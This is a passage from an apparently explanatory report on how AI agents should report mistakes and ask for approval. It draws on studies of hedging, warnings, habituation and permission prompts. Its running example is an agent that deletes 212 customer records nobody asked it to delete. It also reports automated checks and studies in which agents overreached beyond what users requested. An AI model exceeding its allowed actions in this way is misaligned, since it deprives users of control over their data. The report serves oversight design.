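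The two hedges worked differently, which the averages don't show. In the impersonal group, participants rejected 48.0% of the wrong answers that had a hedge and 32.8% of those that didn't. The second figure is almost the same as for people who never saw a hedge. In the first-person group, participants rejected 52.0% of the wrong answers with a hedge and 43.6% of those without one. "I'm not sure" therefore seems to have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. It also made them less willing to use the system again. These breakdowns were exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

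Hedges also cost something on the right answers within each group. An impersonal hedge lowered accuracy on right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points, and raised it on wrong answers by 15.2 points. If a share *w* of the hedged answers is wrong, the hedge does more good than harm when

15.2*w* > 11.7(1 − *w*),

that is, when more than about 43% of them are wrong. For the first-person hedge, which gained 8.4 points and lost 3.7, the threshold is about 31%. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so even random hedges paid off. An agent that is right 95% of the time and hedges everything would do its users a disservice by this measure. It should save its hedges for statements that have a substantial chance of being wrong. What counts as substantial depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer costs ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the thresholds fall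 to about 7% and 4%.

Wording also strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the rates the paper lists are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between 4% and 88% is not. Kim and colleagues, however, found that people still agreed with 73% of answers that began with a first-person hedge. Those answers continued with detailed text and references, which may have restored much of the confidence that the hedge had removed.

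An agent can avoid much of this vagueness by saying exactly what it doesn't know. If it writes "I could not find the youth price, so I estimated it", the family at the aquarium knows which figure to check, whereas after "I'm not sure, but you would save about this much" they would have to search the whole calculation.

### The errors that nobody marked

Readers who check the marked passages may neglect the rest. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) studied 29 professional developers who reviewed programs either on their own or starting from a review written by a language model. Those given the automatic review tended to concentrate on the places it indicated and look less for problems elsewhere. They found more low-severity problems than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones, and they did not save time.

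A little arithmetic shows how marks can help on average and still do harm where it matters. Suppose that a reviewer catches 40% of errors without marks. With marks, the same reviewer catches 90% of marked errors but only 20% of unmarked ones. If the software marks a share *h* of the errors, the overall catch rate is

0.9*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*),

which is better than 40% as soon as the software marks more than about 29% of the errors. Now suppose that it marks 80% of the trivial errors and 10% of the serious ones. The catch rate for trivial errors rises to 76%, while the rate for serious errors falls to 27%. These figures are invented, but a designer who measures only the total would not see the second effect.

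Kamei and colleagues also tested marks that were wrong. After the main experiment, they gave the same 12 people 20 more answers and reversed the checker's judgements for ten of them. Accuracy was 78.6% with the reversed marks and 90.0% with the others. The lower figure is close to the 78.1% for answers with no marks, which may mean that wrong marks mainly cancelled the benefit of correct ones. But the answers were different, and everybody did this part last, so harder questions or fatigue could account for some of the difference.

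A designer can reduce users' neglect of unmarked text by telling them what the marks cover. A note such as "I compared the customer numbers but not the addresses" gives the user a reason to look at the addresses, which marking two sentences in red does not do alone.

### Saying what is at stake

A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is true of every answer, so it can't help a user tell a good answer from a bad one. In terms of probability, the odds that an answer is wrong after the user has read a message equal

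odds before × (chance of the message if the answer is wrong ÷ chance of the message if it is right).

A disclaimer on every answer appears whether or not there is a problem, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of one. At best it reminds people to check, as it may have done with the logic questions. If a line appears only when the agent has deleted something, the user can see that this report differs from yesterday's.

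Korka and colleagues summarise four principles that a security team at Microsoft proposed for warnings. A warning should be necessary, explain the decision, give people something they can realistically do, and be tested with users. The explanation should cover the source of the problem, the consequences, the choices, the evidence, and anything the user knows that the software doesn't. For an agent's report, this means telling the user what happened and to what, what the consequence is, what to do about it and by when.

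The first version of the deletion line changes little except its appearance:

> **I deleted 212 undated records.** They are recoverable for seven days.

If the rest of the report is plain, more users should notice this than noticed item 14. But they could misunderstand it just as easily. It's unclear from "recoverable" who has to recover them, and a user who opens the report on the third day may not know when the seven days began.

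The second version says what the deletion means:

> **I deleted 212 customer records** because they had no date. You did not ask for this. A mailing sent from the merged file will not reach these customers. You can restore the records within seven days.

"Customers" makes it clearer than "records" what is missing, and mentioning the mailing gives the user a reason to care. The second sentence is meant to counter the belief that the agent must have been following instructions. The experiment with the misspelled publisher offers some support for addressing such beliefs directly. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling but installed the software anyway often said that their antivirus program would protect them. One of the 12 designs therefore added a sentence saying that the software was too new for antivirus programs to recognise. With this design, 43% of people installed the software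 from the false publisher, compared with 61% with the plain dialog. Installations from the real publisher were about 64% with either design. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues still considered this one of their weaker designs and did not test it again.

The third version adds the action and the deadline:

> **I deleted 212 customers** because their records had no date. You had not asked for this. A mailing sent from the merged file will not reach them. You can get them back with "Restore 212 customers" until 5 p.m. on Thursday 12 March. After that, nobody can recover them. If you are unsure, you can check the names first.

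The user no longer has to look for the right backup or work out the last day. The names matter because only the user can tell real customers from old test entries.

This version has 56 words and takes about 14 seconds to read. That is reasonable for one item with a deadline, but if the agent wrote all 20 items this way, the report would be longer than the original. The telephone numbers, which can wait, need only a plain sentence.

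## Stopping the user to ask for approval

The last version of the deletion line gives the user everything they need to act, but it is still a passive notice, so they can scroll past it. An approval prompt stops the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. In the customer-file example, the agent would ask before deleting the 212 undated records. The user could hardly miss the prompt, and the records would still be in the file when they saw it. But people can answer a prompt without reading it, and the agent may sit idle for an hour while its user is at lunch.

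### Warnings that block the page

Browser makers faced the same choice in the 2000s, when they began to warn people about phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, invited 60 people to what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase they checked their email, where they found a forged message the researchers had sent. It threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link, which led to an imitation login page. Some participants saw an active warning, which blocked the page until they chose what to do. Others saw a passive warning or none.

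| Warning | Participants | Gave details to a false site |
|---|---|---|
| Active, in Firefox | 20 | 0 |
| Active, in Internet Explorer | 20 | 9 |
| Passive, in Internet Explorer | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and typing dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once because they were already typing when it appeared. It also offered no choices or advice, so the lack of an interruption was not the only reason it failed.

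Both active warnings stopped the user, but only Firefox's protected everybody. Internet Explorer's warning looked like one the browser often showed for minor problems, and half of its group said they recognised it. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Only four of the 20 Firefox users recognised theirs. The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

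Only 13 of the 20 Firefox users read the whole warning, but all 20 left the site. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times before they decided that the websites were broken. They didn't understand the warning, but it still protected their passwords because closing it also closed the page. An approval prompt can likewise protect users who don't read it, if closing it leaves the records where they are.

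Laboratory studies like this one gave browser warnings a poor reputation. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that reputation against 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary use of Firefox and Chrome. Each warning blocked the page. The figures below are click-through rates, the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site.

| Subject of the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
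|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Interrupting people can work, since most of them turned back at five of the six warnings. But most continued past the sixth, Chrome's certificate warning. Many of them may have been right to, because certificate warnings are often false alarms caused by a mistake in how the site's owner set it up. Still, 47% of those who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, enough time to read about six words. People also clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than the rarer types, which suggests fatigue.

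Extra clicks did not clearly deter users from continuing past browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to pass its malware and phishing warnings and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. In Firefox's certificate warning, about 85% of the people who reached the final confirmation completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. They did not vary the number of clicks in an experiment, but their data give little reason to add a second confirmation, such as "Are you sure?" after "Delete 212 customers?"

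### One dangerous command in each session

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than browsers show warnings. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this mode, an automated check blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared this check with people.

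The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%).

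The published counts also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review the commands that the check let through would have added very little. They refused only six of those 116 commands, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

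Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation probably explains part of the drop. Another part probably comes from which testers reached 50 prompts, because those who approve everything immediately get through more prompts. For example, suppose four fifths of the testers were careful and refused 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session, while the rest were hasty and refused 5%. If the early group included all the testers and the late group only the hasty ones, the refusal rates would be 17% and 5% even if nobody's attention changed. To separate the two effects, a study could place the dangerous command at a random position and have every tester complete the same number of prompts.

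The 13.6% also counts only refusals, so it leaves out anyone who noticed the danger but approved the command anyway. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have reasoned that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so it isn't clear in which direction the setting biased the result.

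Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the article announces a change that the result supports. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is less favourable. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It might make the same mistake with a user who asked to "merge and tidy" the customer file. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

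The software developer Simon Willison found the case against constant prompts convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) noted that the check allowed 11% of dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in ordinary work as they did in the experiment, they would still approve most of them.

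### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company interprets this as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex and that users examine plans more carefully.

As with overridden drug alerts, the approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a perfectly attentive user approves 97%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the bad commands. The rate also depends on how often the software repeats a question. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. The click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox, which remembered the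 user's decision about a site, and 90% in Chrome, which asked again at every visit.

Plans get more attention than commands, but users also have more preferences about them. A user may reject a plan because they want another layout or an extra feature, while few people care which command lists the files in a folder. The 39% therefore includes many rejections over taste, so it is a poor measure of how many dangerous steps users would spot in a plan.

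Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they are tired of them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them, and some users had chosen it to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

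Many users say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

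Users may read prompts about deletion more carefully than other prompts. In the same survey, about 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected, though people may well overstate how carefully they read. A request to delete 212 customers during a merge would be both a deletion and unexpected.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

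*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a 2026 browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The results show which dangers people recognise.

| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to settings | 23.8% |
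| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading passwords and keys | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting commands that plainly destroyed something. They were about three times as likely to miss commands that exposed secrets, perhaps because reading a file sounds harmless.

Many of the refusals were mistakes too. Players refused 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step before building a new version, and 59% of requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A player who refuses everything will catch every threat, so a designer who tests an approval prompt has to include harmless requests as well.

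For three of the threats, the command looked routine, but the agent's log showed a reason for suspicion directly above the prompt. Players approved these threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats of a similar kind. The highest approval rate among the three was 64.7%. Some players may have read the log and not understood it, but under time pressure many probably looked only at the prompt. The prompt should therefore include any information that could change the user's answer.

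The miss rates are useful mainly for comparing threats with one another. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Threats are far rarer in real work, and people miss rare targets more often. This may be one reason players missed a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers, who met only one dangerous command per session, approved it 86% of the time. The commands, the stakes and the participants' reasons for taking part also differed.

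### Fewer prompts, and better ones

In one experiment, asking users for approval less often made oversight worse, even if frequent prompts wear people out. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

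The standing rules cut the average number of approval prompts from 18 to about 11. But the group using them blocked only 97 of its 245 overreach actions, or 40%. That rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer.

The rules let through only a few of the overreach actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Setting rules may also have made people feel safer, but the experiment compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause. Eleven prompts are still a lot for 18 actions, so the result doesn't rule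 out a benefit from cutting them to one or two.

Many approval prompts would be hard to answer well even if they were rare. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of existing systems, describes prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so users have to guess. Others show the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. Requests to run a command are the most common kind, but they rarely include the most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed the command instead of its effect on the user's files.

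*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes four principles for a more informative approval prompt. It should restate what the user intended, tie the approval to one exact action, describe the combined consequence of that action and earlier ones, and make claims that the user can check. Describing the combined consequence matters when each step looks harmless. If the agent has already deleted the 212 records and now asks "Empty backup folder?", the request seems routine, but the user needs to know that approving it would make the deletion permanent.

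### Making people think before they answer

A prompt can also require more than a click. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick, habitual judgement and push people to think about a decision, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the machine's. The dialog that made people retype the publisher's name worked similarly.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but a quarter of the suggestions were wrong because the AI had failed to recognise that ingredient. In one forcing design, participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in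 the third, they had to request it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | With forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing made people less likely to copy a wrong AI suggestion, but they still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people without AI did. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than waiting.

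Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time if it appeared at once and 67% with forcing. If both differences are real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. Most agents' requests are wrong far less often than that. Forcing therefore suits only a few decisions already identified as doubtful or high-stakes, unless missing an error is much worse than rejecting a good suggestion.

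Participants also tended to give lower trust and preference ratings to the designs with which they did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though they may need the help least. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may put up with such friction, while users in everyday settings tend to abandon systems that demand it.

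A later test used plans, which are closer to what agents present. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

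The group that checked assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the paper recommends this method. But the difference was significant only compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no forcing. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the result for accuracy reversed, and the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions check as with no forcing (odds ratio 0.45). A designer can't safely conclude from this that questions about assumptions help people judge a plan.

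### Asking before the deletion

When is it worth stopping someone? *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five considerations: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or systems, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in this setting. These are sensible, but nearly every action raises at least one of them, so a designer also needs a way to weigh them. A prompt saves more than it costs if

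*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the user would object to the action, *c* is the chance that a user who would object notices and refuses, *L* is the loss that refusing prevents and *t* is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user wants the undated customers, and that rebuilding their records would take two hours. Even if *c* is only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, a prompt saves about five minutes on average and takes perhaps half a minute to answer. For one of the agent's own temporary files, with a 0.1% chance that the user would object and five minutes at stake, a prompt saves a small fraction of a second on average. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that each needless prompt may lower *c* for the next one.

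Most of the agent's work on the customer file doesn't come close to justifying a prompt.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Did the user ask for it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match and combine customers | Yes, from the original files | Yes | Continue |
| Leave odd telephone numbers alone | Nothing to undo | Not mentioned | Mention it in the report |
| Keep the later of two addresses | Yes, from the original files | Not mentioned | Mention it in the report |
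| Delete 212 undated records | Only for seven days | No | Ask first |

The deletion is a closer call than it looks, because the user could restore the records from the report within a week. If the agent had fifty such decisions to make, a single notice with an undo button might be better than fifty prompts. But it has only one, the user did not request the deletion, and only the user knows whether the undated customers are real. (If the agent simply left the records in the file, it would not have to ask at all.)

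The agent should ask about all 212 records together, as soon as it has found them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) reports a study in which 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time when the agents asked for confirmation at selected points than when they asked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred this. Asking early saves work because nobody has to redo the steps that came after a mistake. The planning stage may be too early to ask, because the agent might not discover that some dates are missing until it has opened the files.

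The prompt could read:

> **What should I do with 212 customers whose records have no date?** You asked me to merge the files, not to remove anyone. If I delete these customers, a mailing from the merged file will not reach them, and nobody can recover them after seven days.
>
> Keep them / Show me the names / Delete them

This prompt borrows from cognitive forcing by making the user choose what happens to the records. "Allow deletion?" would instead invite them to agree with a choice the agent had already made. No option is selected in advance, so pressing Enter by habit does nothing. If the user closes the prompt or doesn't reply, the records stay, and the agent can go on merging the dated ones in the meantime.

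## Repeating a warning without teaching people to ignore it

An agent that asks before it deletes anything needs a user who is there to answer. Many agents will instead act, report what they did and give the user some time to object, as in the customer-file example. A user who reads on Thursday that 212 customers are missing, and means to restore them the following week, may need a reminder. Each repetition helps people remember a fact, but they also give the message less attention each time.

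In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for series of nonsense syllables and found that 38 repetitions spread over three days helped him as much as 68 on a single day. But repetition can also weaken people's response to a warning. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan people as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning was shown and kept falling after that.

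This matters less when the user only has to remember a message than when they have to read a new one each time. The missing customers are one fact with one deadline, so a user who remembers it can safely ignore the third reminder. But the bold line or coloured box in which an agent reports decisive items may contain a deletion this week and an unexpected payment the next. A user who has stopped reading the box will miss the payment, even if they remember the deletion.

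### Habituated, tired or unconvinced

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that people habituate to a repeated sight because the brain compares it with a model formed from earlier views and responds more weakly when the two match. During a pause, the model fades and the response partly returns, which researchers call recovery. People don't decide to habituate and often don't know that they have. Habituation differs from habit, which is an action that a cue sets off automatically. The paper notes that habituation belongs to the attention stage of the C-HIP model and habit to the behaviour stage.

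Researchers can test whether tiredness explains a weaker response to a repeated warning by showing something new, because tiredness would weaken the response to that too. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software, six times each. Activity fell steadily over the six showings in most of the brain regions that responded to repetition, but rose in two regions in a network associated with mind wandering. Another 20 screenshots, scattered through the session, appeared only once and drew a stronger response in nearly every region than the last showing of the repeated images. The participants could therefore still respond, but responded less to what they had already seen.

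A user who skips warnings because earlier ones were false alarms would probably start reading them again if told that the false alarms had stopped, but a habituated user might keep skipping them. Asking people why they skip warnings is an unreliable way to tell the two apart. In a 2012 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may have been habituated, or they may have sensibly concluded that warnings are usually false alarms.

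The distinction affects what a designer should change. Rest helps a tired user and partly helps a habituated one. Changing how a warning looks should help only against habituation, because a user who has concluded that the warnings are worthless will think the same of one in a new color.

### Five days in a scanner

Most experiments on habituation fit all the repetitions into one session, so they can't show whether attention returns overnight. In their first experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time each day for five days. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each and rated how serious the content of each warning was. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same and appeared four times a day. Another twenty were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed each time they were shown. These also appeared four times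 a day, once with an added symbol, once with a red background, once jiggling and once zooming.

The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.25 each time a warning was shown again, so the fourth showing got about 0.76 fewer than the first. Overnight, participants regained about 0.37, roughly half of what they had lost during the day. The remaining loss of about 0.4 a day accounts for most of the decline over the week.

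Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but didn't stop it. Within a day, fixations on polymorphic warnings fell by about 0.20 per showing, compared with 0.31 for fixed ones. Brain scans also showed less habituation to the polymorphic warnings in several regions. But attention to them recovered no better overnight than attention to the fixed warnings, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

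These participants saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, and none of the warnings required a decision. The experiment shows that a day's rest is too short for full recovery from exposure this heavy. An agent's user might see only one decisive item a week and may recover completely in between.

### Seventy-one warnings in three weeks

The second experiment measured what people did, at a more ordinary rate of about five warnings a day. Every weekday for three weeks, students downloaded three Android apps and ranked them. They believed the app store was independent, but the researchers had built it. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting their photos, recording through the microphone at any time and selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on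 these four before they began, and were told in the instructions that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

The analysis covers 102 students and excludes 32 who dropped out early. The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 71 each, and 2,695 of these included a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and varied among 16 designs for the other 47. Half of the designs were animated, and those 47 students got a new set of four every four days.

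| Warning | Refused forbidden permissions at the start | Refused them after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87% | 55% |
| Polymorphic | 87% | 76% |

By the end, students with the fixed warning accepted 45% of the forbidden permissions, compared with 24% in the other group. They still cared about the permissions. In a closing survey, the two groups together rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones such as setting an alarm. The students knew the rule and still broke it, so another lesson on it would probably have done little for them.

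The decline built up gradually. In the researchers' statistical model, every warning a student saw, harmless or not, multiplied the odds of refusing the next forbidden permission by about 0.973 if the warning was fixed and 0.988 if it was polymorphic. A refusal rate of 87% means odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7. After 71 warnings the odds are

6.7 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.0 for the fixed warning, and

6.7 × 0.988⁷¹ ≈ 2.8 for the polymorphic one,

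which correspond to refusal rates of about 50% and 74%, close to those the researchers observed. A drop of less than 3% per warning would be invisible from one day to the next. Nearly two thirds of the warnings contained nothing forbidden, and in this model they wore down the response as much as the others did.

A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, but the evidence is thin. The result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the direction the researchers predicted.

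Habituation may not explain the whole decline in refusals. Nothing bad happened to students who accepted a forbidden permission, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet refusals stayed high in the polymorphic group. That is a good argument that something else caused the 21-point gap between the groups. But refusals in the polymorphic group still fell by 11 points, which could be partly a reasoned response to the lack of consequences.

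Unlike the fixed warning, some of the polymorphic warnings flashed, flipped or swung, so their advantage might have come partly from being conspicuous as well as from changing. Both groups started at 87%, which counts against this, but a proper test would have needed a third group that saw a single animated warning that never changed. A 2007 experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón offers some evidence that change itself helps. It only shuffled the positions of a dialog's buttons, and people ignored the dialog less often in risky situations.

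### Ignoring a warning on first sight

A user can be habituated to a warning they have never seen. If the brain compares each new sight with a stored model, a new warning that looks like an old notification will match that model closely enough to get only a weak response. Researchers call this generalisation of habituation. Software companies unintentionally encourage it because their guidelines ask developers to make all messages look alike. Users also have many notifications to habituate to, an average of 26 a day in an analysis of 40,191 Android users.

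*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this online with 600 people. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each picture of Batman on a web page was a photograph or a cartoon. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. At some point a security warning, apparently triggered by the web page, appeared instead. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture, before any notifications. The others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

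The four warnings all imitated messages from the Firefox browser. Two looked much like the score notification, and two looked quite different. The percentages below are converted from the odds the researchers published.

| Warning | Resembled the notification | Accepted with no notifications before it | Accepted after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closely | 25% | 46% |
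| Install an add-on | Fairly closely | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Little | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | Little | 3% | 3% |

Fourteen harmless notifications nearly doubled the share of people who gave away their location. The increase for the add-on is less certain, because it too is significant only in a one-sided test. People were no more likely to accept the two warnings that looked different.

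Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They dismissed it no faster after 14 notifications than after none, so general tiredness can't explain why people moved the mouse faster over the warnings by then. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The warnings also differed in subject as well as appearance, which weakens the comparison between them. A request to save a program may have alarmed people sorting pictures of Batman, regardless of its appearance.

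A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI. The researchers again found that habituation to notifications carried over to warnings, and that developers could limit this by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. They add that the carry-over may affect even people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification, because it happens without awareness.

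*Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, an earlier plan for a brain-imaging study, gives the reason for changing the response. People learn a routine for dismissing messages, nearly always ending in a click, and apply it to any message that allows it. A warning that they have to swipe or drag along a slider interrupts the routine. The dialogs that made people retype a publisher's name similarly kept some of their effect after many repetitions.

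Agents can easily cause this problem. If an agent shows "Task complete", "File saved" and "212 customers deleted" in identical grey boxes, dismissing the first two teaches the user to dismiss the third. This may be why the testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 approval prompts, most of which were routine.

### One reminder or two

Even if every showing weakens attention, repeating a message can help, because people forget and a second message can reach those who missed the first. The clearest evidence comes from reminders for medical appointments. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018) describes a trial with 54,066 patients of Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health care provider. Patients received a text message or an automated call three days before their visit, one day before, or at both times.

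| Reminder | All patients who missed the visit | Patients at high risk who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 5.8% | 25.0% |
| One day before | 5.3% | 24.2% |
| Both | 4.4% | 20.5% |

The high-risk group was the quarter of patients rated most likely to miss a visit by a statistical model, mainly because they had recently missed others. In that group, the second reminder prevented one missed visit for every 25 patients. Among everyone else, it prevented one for every 1,328, because nearly all of them came anyway.

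Patients who got two reminders were as satisfied as those who got one. However, the survey included only people who had kept their appointments, so it would have missed anyone who stayed away because the messages annoyed them. The trial lasted two months, too short to show whether patients would start to ignore the reminders over several years.

The form of a reminder may matter as much as the number of reminders. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with about 12,000 patients in which 23% of those who got no reminder missed their appointment, compared with 17% after an automated call and 14% after a call from a member of staff. The live call may have worked better because it was harder to ignore or because patients could reply, but the figures don't show which.

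More than two messages can sometimes help. In one experiment, 138 students at Peking University read 60 short social media posts, of which between 3 and 30 reported, in slightly different words, that an energy drink contained illegal additives. Students who saw the report 9, 15 or 21 times thought the drink more dangerous than those who saw it 3 times. At 30 times, the perceived danger fell back. *Risk Salience Moderates the Relationship Between over Repetition of Risky Information* (Mahida, Shoaib and Obrecht, 2017) found a similar trend.

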